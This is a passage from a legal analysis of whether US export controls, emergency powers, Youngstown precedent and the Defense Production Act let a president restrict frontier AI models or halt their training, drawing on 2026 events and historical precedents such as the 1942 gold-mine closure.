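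Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that section 4817(b)(2) requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one. That answer addresses the letters in general but leaves open whether the department can skip the statutory steps when it relies on section 4817.

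The harder legal problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in Paris types a question and reads the reply. The model's weights, the numerical settings it acquires in training, stay on the company's servers. For foreigners inside the United States, the department has to rely on the regulations' "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country.

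Much therefore depends on the word "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model does not qualify. The department explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The industry has relied on them since, and they are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

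The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, access gradually gives the technology away. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny, because it has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program with a lot of work, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from deemed exports. It is hard to see why access to a model should count as a release because the model can be copied with similar effort, when access to a program does not.

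Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that some of a model's answers are technology under the regulations. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count, and a company clearly releases an answer to the person who asked for it. However, Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled items that their answers would help to build. To justify a ban on all access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

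On 15 June, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called its legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review had the text and called the basis "novel and uncertain", which seems right for ordinary users. Sanctions law might have covered some cloud services, but it exempts informational materials, and that exemption would have given Anthropic a different defence.

No judge has decided whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5, and on 23 June it sued the government in Washington. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion wanted the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). A week later the government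 lifted the controls, and by the end of July Legion had dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane (2026)). The government can therefore send the same letter again, and its legality would still be in doubt.

### From a voluntary framework to a requirement in practice

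OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

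OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", but that cooperating was the surest way to a broad launch. The administration approved that launch on 8 July. The officials' request had delayed a leading product by about two weeks.

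Washington forced the withdrawal under a policy that was formally voluntary. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An abandoned draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

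Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Critics read the letter to Anthropic as a contradiction of this promise. The letter certainly went against the spirit of the promise, but the clause limits only what officials may base on that one section. Elsewhere in the order, Trump left the agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Lutnick relied on one of them. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order without a statute behind it. Because the clause covers "development" as well as release, a president who wanted to stop training could not claim that this framework allowed it, and would have to find the power in a statute.

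The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know at that point, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it. Tech Policy Press accepts that some of the technical tests should be secret, but wants a public threshold so that developers can tell whether they are under review.

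Critics call the result de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the White House now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, all without a clear mandate from Congress. The think tank accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but asks for disclosure, judicial review and a role for Congress. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had reached a similar conclusion within days of the shutdown.

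Kessler's testimony supports them. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. After June, developers had a strong reason to take part. "De facto licensing" therefore accurately describes the release of frontier models, at least those with strong hacking abilities, but not their development, because a company needs nobody's permission to train one.

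### Could a similar letter stop training?

The June letter did not restrict Anthropic's training. The company's American staff could keep using Mythos 5 internally and building its successor. During the eighteen days, Anthropic trained its new classifier, working closely with the government that had restricted the model. The department could not simply have extended the licence rule to training, because purely domestic training involves no export.

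Extending the order from one company to all of them would be easier. Lutnick could have written to every frontier developer on the same day. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead set technical criteria and publish a control for every model that meets them, using a temporary category it keeps for items not yet on its main list. Competitors would then face the same rule, and nobody could call it a vendetta against one company, but it would still govern who receives a model.

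The department could slow training indirectly by barring foreign employees from unreleased models. The June letter already covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and the legal basis for this is stronger. An engineer who works directly with the weights has the technology itself, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone such access probably is a release. Because the regulations also cover source code, a broader letter might cover the code a company uses to train its models. Foreign employees who only query a model through an internal website are in much the same position as customers, so the argument about potential access would protect them too.

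Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on weights would make it very difficult for American laboratories to attract foreign talent, and could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the faults that worry the government. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with 100,000 chips, employs 1,000 researchers, 300 of them on temporary visas. A letter would take those 300 off its frontier models. The other 700 would still have all the chips and AI models that write most of the code, and a training run already under way would continue. Larkfield would probably slow down, though nobody could predict or measure by how much, and a competitor with fewer foreign staff would slow down less. Some of the 300 might take their knowledge to another country. Chinese negotiators could hardly accept this as a halt, since it would exclude their own citizens while Americans went on training.

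According to Mayer Brown, the department also ended the staff ban after only two weeks, when the letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5.

A president might achieve more by threatening to send such a letter. Investors had valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It obeyed within five hours an order that many lawyers doubted, then made commitments to get its models back. An administration could tell every developer that its models would need export licences until it stopped training. But a court would ask what stopping a training run in Texas has to do with foreign military intelligence, and the companies would have far more reason to sue than Anthropic had over an eighteen-day withdrawal. The threat would also weaken with time. The June letter shut the models down worldwide only because Anthropic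 could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones, and a company that expected another letter could start checking nationality and keep its American business.

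## Could a president halt training under emergency powers?

Suppose a president opens talks with China on frontier training and orders that no domestic company may train a model beyond 10²⁶ FLOP, counted over the model's whole life, for six months while talks proceed. Companies could keep running finished models for customers. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, which controlled who could receive two models, this order would control what every American developer computes in its own buildings, even if nothing crosses a border.

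A president can order private companies to stop a lawful activity only with authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution. The first place to look for that authority is the statutes that give presidents extra powers in an emergency.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined which existing laws could support a system for tracking and licensing AI chips, training and releases. They concluded that no combination could support a complete system. They ranked the Defense Production Act first for likely usefulness, export controls second and emergency powers third, ahead of conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. Among the emergency powers, they thought IEEPA was promising and the Communications Act much less so. The ranking is a poor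 guide to legal strength, because they declined to estimate how any of these uses would fare in court.

It is also out of date. President Trump has since revoked the 2023 executive order that based its reporting rules for developers and cloud companies on the Defense Production Act and IEEPA. Export controls look stronger than they did in 2024, at least for blocking access to finished models, because the US government used them for this in June 2026 and no court stopped it. IEEPA looks weaker, because the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it did not authorize Trump's tariffs.

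### What IEEPA requires

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, and presidents use it mainly to impose sanctions. By the institute's count, IEEPA was the only or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case, the U.S. Supreme Court set out how the International Emergency Economic Powers Act works. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president may then regulate, prevent or prohibit a long list of dealings, including the use of property, but only "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

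Declaring the emergency would be easier for a president than using it to halt training. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. Congress can end one only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review the declaration.

The president would find it harder to show that the threat comes from abroad, because most of the public evidence of danger is domestic. American models carried out the Hugging Face breach, and METR measured faster progress inside an American company. The president would have to describe the threat differently, perhaps as China's own frontier programme or the race between the two countries.

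The order would then have to "deal with" that threat. Stopping American companies would not directly affect Chinese ones, so it would help only if it persuaded China to stop as well. The trade court that heard one of the tariff cases in 2025 rejected similar reasoning. Trump had imposed some of the tariffs to make Canada, Mexico and China act against drug trafficking, and the judges held that gaining leverage over those countries did not count as dealing with the trafficking. The Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds, so the point remains open. A president could fairly argue that a halt offered in exchange for a Chinese halt is more closely connected to the threat than a tariff on unrelated goods, though the argument would be easier to make once China had offered something.

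### Do foreigners have an interest in a training run?

The powers listed in IEEPA suit a halt quite well. A president may "prohibit" the "use" of property, and a training run uses chips, buildings, code and data. But a foreign country or national must have an interest in that property, which is difficult to establish.

Foreigners own shares in companies such as Google and Meta, which is the most obvious basis for arguing that IEEPA covers those companies' chips. Under ordinary company law, however, owning shares in a company does not mean owning its chips. Government lawyers would reply that the phrase "any interest" is very broad. If they won, IEEPA would cover nearly everything that large American companies own, because almost all such companies have some foreign shareholders. Judges would be reluctant to turn a law about foreign property into a general power over American business.

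Foreign customers are a weaker basis for an order to halt training. A bank in Paris may have a contract for answers from a finished model, and a president could probably forbid the company to serve the bank. But such an order would leave that contract alone and stop work on the next model, in which the bank has no legal interest.

A foreign investor who owns a data centre gives a president a better basis for using emergency powers. Suppose a foreign fund owns the building and equipment that hold 20,000 of the 100,000 chips used by Larkfield, the invented company. A president could probably forbid training there. Larkfield would then move customers' work into that building and train elsewhere, since its other 80,000 chips are enough for the 55,000 it devotes to frontier development. It could also buy the fund out.

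IEEPA would be more useful for closing gaps in a halt. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to report deals with foreigners that might lead to the training of an advanced model useful for cyberattacks. The rule relied on an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over hacking from abroad. During talks, a president could go further and bar foreign developers from renting American data centres, though this would not stop American companies from training models there.

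### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let a president restrict personal communications or the import and export of "informational materials". Congress widened the second exemption through the Berman Amendments, which protect the flow of materials such as books and films, even from sanctioned countries. *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that these limits would make it hard to shut down computer programs and communication services. The Institute for Law & AI is less sure, because nobody has settled whether the exemption covers sending a model's weights abroad.

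The exemption matters less for a ban on training than AEI suggests, because it protects information that crosses a border, and a training run can stay inside one building. It would matter more if the government relied on foreign customers to establish the foreign interest, because those customers receive text and code, and that is the exchange Congress has most clearly protected.

### What the Supreme Court decided about tariffs

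In 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 20 February 2026 that the tariffs were unlawful. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to tax it. IEEPA uses nine verbs to describe what the president may do, and none had previously been used to raise revenue.

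This does not directly rule out a halt, which raises no revenue and relies on "prohibit", one of the nine verbs. But the majority also described what the verbs authorise as "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company training a model in Texas is not a foreign actor, and the training is not foreign commerce. The Court said it was not trying to define the full extent of the president's power over imports, so the description is not a ruling on every use of IEEPA. But all six justices in the majority agreed to it, and a judge hearing a challenge to a halt would probably start with that description.

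The justices disagreed about a wider rule, the major questions doctrine. Under it, judges require clear authorisation from Congress when the executive claims a power of extraordinary economic or political importance. General words that could be stretched to fit are not enough. In 2022 the Court refused to read a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million workers. In 2023 it refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules as permission to cancel $430 billion of debt.

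Only three justices relied on the doctrine in the tariff case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). That part of the opinion therefore does not bind lower courts.

| Justices | Trump's tariffs | Demand for clear authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unlawful | Applies, including to emergency statutes |
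| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Not needed, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | IEEPA is clear enough, and the doctrine should not extend to foreign affairs statutes |

Any judge who accepts the major questions doctrine would almost certainly treat a halt as a major question. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have "no doubt" that a system of government approval for AI would count as one, and they note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

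The votes are harder to predict. Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine partly because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, and he left open whether an exception might apply to other powers. A halt that supports negotiations is closer to diplomacy, where presidents have their own authority. Kavanaugh's group might find that persuasive, but they might also see an order to American companies as domestic regulation. Kagan and the justices who joined her have often read broad regulatory statutes generously, as Gorsuch complained in a separate opinion. The Regulatory Review argues that the doctrine looks weaker after the case.

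A government lawyer could therefore hope for support from several sources. But IEEPA concerns property in which foreigners have an interest, so a nationwide halt that relied on IEEPA alone would probably lose in court, with or without the major questions doctrine.

Congress has passed no law on AI training that authorises presidents to act as clearly as tariff law does. After the ruling, Trump turned to section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge on imports of up to 15 per cent for up to 150 days when the country has serious balance-of-payments problems. Lawyers dispute whether trade deficits qualify, but Congress clearly meant presidents to have the power to impose surcharges.

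Even an unlawful order can stay in force for months. Trump announced the worldwide tariffs on 2 April 2025, and lower courts let them stay in force during the appeals, so they lasted more than ten months. If judges treated a six-month halt the same way, it would end before the Supreme Court ruled.

### The hostage settlement with Iran

The closest precedent for making private companies give way to a negotiation is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). After Iranian militants took American embassy staff hostage in 1979, President Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States. Companies to which Iran owed money sued, and some obtained court orders against the frozen assets. In January 1981 Iran agreed to release the hostages, and in return the United States agreed to end the lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that said Iran owed it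 more than $3 million for work on nuclear power sites, sued to save its case.

The Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that IEEPA allowed the president to cancel the court orders against Iranian assets, which were plainly foreign property. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices found no authority in the text of IEEPA for suspending the claims themselves, but upheld the suspension because the statute indicated that Congress accepted broad executive action in this area. Presidents had been settling their citizens' claims against foreign governments since the eighteenth century, and Congress had gone along with the practice.

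This decision would help a president defend a halt. The Court let Carter and his successor, Ronald Reagan, give up something that belonged to private companies because a bargain with a hostile government required it, even though the companies had not consented and no statute clearly authorized it.

When the Supreme Court decided Dames & Moore v. Regan, the agreement with Iran was already signed and the hostages were home. An order halting AI training would apply while negotiators were still talking, perhaps without result. Dames & Moore could also take its claim to an international tribunal, whereas an AI company could not recover six months of lost development. The claims in that case concerned debts owed by a foreign state, which presidents had dealt with for generations. Presidents have no similar practice of stopping an American industry to help diplomats, so there has been none for Congress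 to accept.

In 1981 the justices stressed that they were deciding only the case before them, and in the tariff case the U.S. Supreme Court called that decision "exceedingly narrow". The decision would help a president more at the end of talks than at the start, because once China had signed an agreement accepting matching limits, government lawyers could at least argue that the halt carried out a settlement. They would still have to explain why a decision about debts owed by Iran should apply to AI training in the United States.

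### Closing stations and data centres

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) gives presidents power over radio and wire communications. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law traces it to a 1912 radio law that the government used in the First World War, and calls the modern version "little used and largely forgotten".

A president can easily trigger subsection (c) by proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a "public peril or disaster" or another national emergency, or by acting to preserve American neutrality. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) objects that the act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would restrain a president. Once the subsection is triggered, the president may close radio stations and certain other devices, or put them under government control.

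A data centre is plainly not a radio station. To count as one of the other devices, it would have to be capable of emitting electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Almost any computer meets the first condition, since chips that switch billions of times a second give off some radiation in that range. The second condition dates from the early Cold War, when officials feared that enemy bombers would find American cities by following radio signals. A data centre does not meet it, because no pilot could navigate by the stray radiation from its servers.

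The Institute for Law & AI considers a looser reading, in which the power might cover computers running AI systems that can help with navigation. It doubts that courts would agree, and notes that no president has used subsection (c). The doubt seems justified, because the text is about devices that emit signals, not software that can help with navigation.

Subsection (d) covers wire communications, and data centres exchange messages with their customers over cables. But a president can use it only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States, which would be a poor way to begin negotiations with the country presumably making the threat. The imagined order is also meant to stop training while letting inference continue. If officials cut a data centre's outside connections, customers would lose their service, but the chips inside could go on training. Closing the whole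 site would stop both training and inference.

### Truman's steel mills

If no statute allows a president to halt training, he or she could claim that the Constitution itself grants that power. Harry Truman tried this kind of argument in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he lacked the authority.

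Later courts have relied most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who judged a president's power by what Congress had done. Jackson described three situations:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.
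3. The action conflicts with the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then at its lowest, and courts rarely uphold it.

The government would need a statute to place the hypothetical order in the first category. Without one, it would argue that the order falls in the zone of twilight, because Congress has passed no law permitting or forbidding a halt in frontier training and presidents have constitutional authority to negotiate with other countries.

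The companies would argue for the third category. They would say that Congress wrote limits into its emergency statutes, such as the foreign interest in property, and that a president may not escape those limits by ignoring the statutes. Truman lost partly on a similar argument, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes and had decided against it. Congress has made no such decision about AI training, so the zone of twilight fits better. The order would still fail, because regulating domestic industry is normally the job of Congress. Truman lost even though his link to events abroad was at least as strong, since American soldiers were fighting in Korea and needed the steel.

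The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* makes a more confident case for presidential power. It proposes an executive order on AI that could expire after a year unless the president renewed it, and describes this as an "inherent emergency power" that Congress could override. It argues that *Youngstown* would not apply because the order would fall short of outright nationalisation.

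That distinction helps less with a halt. Truman took control of the steel mills to keep them producing, and he left their managers in charge. A halt would leave ownership alone but stop the work. It is hard to say which is the greater intrusion, and a company racing its competitors might well prefer a government official nominally in charge to a halt. The New Republic also compares its proposal to taking the Manhattan Project away from private enterprise, but that project belonged to the government from the start, in a war that Congress had declared. When the government wanted lasting control over atomic research after the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Mark and Scher treat as the model for restricting AI research.

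### Who thinks the existing powers are enough?

Officials tend to sound more confident than lawyers. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official on Trump's AI task force, has vowed to use a range of executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate. During the Biden administration, the Center for American Progress' *The White House* listed IEEPA among the powers that might address AI and urged agencies not to wait for new laws, though it said each of its proposals needed further vetting.

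Neither Michael nor the think tank had a nationwide halt in mind. Michael was talking about getting companies to cooperate, and a government can sometimes do that by threatening action it would struggle to defend in court. Many of the think tank's detailed proposals concerned federal grants and contracts, where the government can attach conditions to the money it provides.

Lawyers who have considered compulsory rules for the whole industry mostly doubt that a president could impose them. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, thought IEEPA and the Communications Act "can be dismissed fairly easily" as grounds for a president to order developers to submit their models for vetting. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that even a Supreme Court majority aligned with Trump would not rush to approve a mandatory permit system with no plausible statute behind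 it. AEI thinks Congress would probably have to write new provisions before a president could order a pause. Vetting and permits would interfere with a company less than a complete halt to its frontier training would, so these doubts apply at least as strongly to an order to halt training.

Mark and Scher, who want Congress to pass new laws, acknowledge that emergency powers might let a president restrict dangerous AI "in a true emergency". This is the most plausible exception. If a model had just caused a disaster, and especially if a foreign government had stolen or misused it, a president could point to a threat from abroad and judges would hesitate to interfere. A halt to support scheduled negotiations is harder to present as an emergency measure, because Congress would seem to have time to act during talks that may last for months.

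A president who wanted to order a halt anyway would probably cite several statutes at once and rely mainly on the Defense Production Act's allocation power, which does not require a foreign interest in property.

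## Could the Defense Production Act stop training, by order or by agreement?

The Defense Production Act dates from the first months of the Korean War. A president could try to use it to halt training, either by ordering the companies to stop or by having them agree among themselves to stop. Government approval of such an agreement would give the companies a defence against antitrust suits.

### The Act expires on 11 December

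Most of the Act's powers end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, they lapsed in 1990–91 and again in October 2025, returning that November. Congress has since renewed them for months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that a defence bill passed in December 2025 moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026.

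Congress then extended the date by ten weeks, to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap budget law (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed it 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and President Trump signed it on 2 September.

The Act is therefore in force on 5 December but expires six days later, the same day government funding runs out. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested 31 March as the new deadline, and some Democrats preferred February. The last stopgap extended the Act along with the budget, so the next one probably will too. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would instead extend the Act by five years, and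 Palmer (2026) proposed the same extension in June in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

The Defense Production Act would expire before a six-month halt ordered today ended. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that during a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts but can carry out those they have already signed, because a saving clause protects existing contracts. An order to stop using chips is not a contract, so the companies would argue that it expired with the Act.

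The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions of the Act that are permanent, including sections 707 and 708. Section 707 protects a company from damages for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Section 708 allows competitors to make agreements that would otherwise risk breaking antitrust law. Companies can therefore still make such agreements when Congress lets the power to give orders lapse.

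### What section 101 allows

Section 101(a) contains the Act's main powers to give orders. The president may require a company to accept defence contracts that it is capable of performing, and to perform them before its other work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this queue-jumping and notes that the government uses it regularly, including for software.

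The allocation power goes further, letting the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who described this wording as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The government used the power during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and during the COVID-19 pandemic to redirect medical supplies to American use. Presidents have otherwise rarely used it.

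Under section 101(b), the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after making two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

Under the Act, a company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000. That is trivial to a frontier developer, but its executives also face up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order compliance.

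Officials could in theory use priority contracts to take up the chips a company uses for training. Larkfield, the invented company, devotes 55,000 of its 100,000 chips to frontier development. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the government could rent those chips for six months for about $720 million. But Larkfield could then move chips from its ordinary customers to training. To prevent that, the government would have to rent all 100,000 for about $1.3 billion, and those customers would lose their service. A judge would also ask what defence work needed so much computing. The allocation power fits better because it lets the president attach conditions to how a company uses its own equipment.

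### The Act's two encounters with AI

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used Title VII of the Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, to make developers report on their training, safety test results and model weights. Republicans called even this overreach, and Trump rescinded the order. The Act still lets a president demand such reports, and a president planning a halt would want them early to find out who is training what.

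On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened a much more forceful use of the Act. He told Dario Amodei that he would invoke it unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose.

Rozenshtein thought the answer depended on whether the government was demanding an existing product or a new one. If Claude without the contractual restrictions was the same product on different terms, the allocation power's language about conditions favoured the Pentagon. If the restrictions were part of the product, the Pentagon was demanding something Anthropic did not make, which the Act does not clearly allow. Commerce Department regulations generally let a company reject priority orders for items it does not supply.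 An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been even harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

No court decided the question, because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Anthropic's strongest argument would not help a company told to stop training, since nobody would be asking it to make anything, but the government's strongest argument, the breadth of the words "upon such conditions", would still apply.

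### Can a power to allocate chips forbid their use?

The government would start with the Act's text, under which chips are materials and data centres are facilities. Requiring a company to use all its computing power for outside customers would dictate how it divides its facilities between uses, which is an ordinary meaning of "allocate". The AI Futures Project's customer-only rule could therefore become an allocation order with little redrafting. A ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP would look much less like an allocation order.

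Government lawyers could also point to the Commerce Department's allocation regulations. These allow a type of order called a directive, which can require a company to refrain from an action, stop or reduce production of an item, or not use particular facilities. The National Production Authority issued such an order in October 1950, weeks after the Act became law, when it banned new construction of buildings for amusement and recreation, including bowling alleys and dance halls, to save materials for defence.

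The Supreme Court read an earlier allocation power just as broadly in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). After a fuel oil dealer in Washington broke wartime rationing rules, officials cut off its supplies. The Court held that the power to allocate scarce goods includes the power to withhold them from a dealer who distributes them badly.

The companies would reply that in each case somebody else needed the goods. Officials stopped the construction of bowling alleys because steel was short, and cut off the dealer so its oil would reach customers with ration coupons. A halt on training isn't meant to free chips for anyone else. The customer-only rule would leave unsold chips idle, which is hard to call an allocation. The department's regulations reserve allocation mainly for times when supplies are too short to meet defence needs.

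The companies would also cite section 101(b), which lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace only after finding that the material is scarce and critical and that defence needs could not be met otherwise. Advanced AI chips arguably meet the first condition, but a halt meets no defence need for chips. The government could fairly reply that a halt would control how a few companies use chips they already own, rather than the general distribution of chips. Section 101(b) also refers only to materials, so officials could write the order about data centres, which are facilities. This might avoid section 101(b), but the government would still have to explain what the allocation was for.

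That depends on the meaning of "national defense". The Act's definition includes military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has broadened it over the years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. A president could argue that a halt protects power grids and banks from attack by the next generation of models, and the Hugging Face breach would be good evidence. The diplomatic purpose would be harder to fit within the definition. The Conference Board, a business research group, quotes language from the Act about meeting "our national security and foreign policy objectives", but a general statement of purpose is weaker legal support than the definition.

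Presidents of both parties have already stretched the Act a long way, nearly always to increase production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that it has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. In October 2026, for instance, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million to expand petroleum production, storage and logistics at American refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). A judge who believes in the major questions doctrine would notice that no president has used the Act in peacetime to shut down an industry's main research work. But that judge would also have to admit, as Rozenshtein does, that Congress wrote the statute expressly to let presidents direct private companies.

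The Act's allocation power is a better basis for a halt than anything in IEEPA or the Communications Act, but it would probably still fail if the president's stated reason were to help negotiations. The order would stand a better chance if it sent computing power to an identifiable defence use, such as finding and repairing flaws in critical software before attackers exploit them. The public evidence suggests there would be plenty of such work, but that work would not justify idling the chips left over.

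### The gold mines Washington closed in 1942

The United States has closed an entire industry by order once before, using an allocation power. By 1942 it was short of copper and other metals needed for weapons, and the mines producing them were short of skilled workers. Gold had little military use, so on 8 October the War Production Board, which ran the wartime economy, issued Limitation Order L-208 to close gold mines it considered nonessential.

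The owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop all operations except the maintenance needed to keep the mines safe and the equipment in repair. Very small mines were exempt. The board hoped that the miners, equipment and supplies would move to mines producing copper and other essential metals. It later restricted the owners' sales of certain machinery. The government never took possession of the mines, and it lifted the order in the summer of 1945.

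In 1952 Congress allowed the owners to sue for their losses even though the normal time limit had passed. The Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government, agreed with them that the order had taken their property. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) and held that the government owed them nothing. The government had not occupied or used the mines, and the majority thought that owners could be required to bear temporary economic restrictions in wartime without payment. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that an order that closed the mines had the same practical effect as a temporary seizure.

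L-208 closely resembles a halt on AI training. It applied to a whole industry, left ownership unchanged, allowed upkeep and was temporary. The board's power came from the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the president allocate materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. Congress reused nearly the same words in the Defense Production Act of 1950. A government lawyer could argue that Congress knew officials had used that language to close the gold mines and chose to keep it.

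| | Gold mines, 1942 | AI training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Second War Powers Act, now expired | Defense Production Act |
| Circumstances | Declared war | No war; talks with a rival |
| Required finding | Defence needs will cause a shortage | Scarcity, if section 101(b) applies |
| What the closure frees | Miners and equipment for copper and other metals | Chips that may have no other use |
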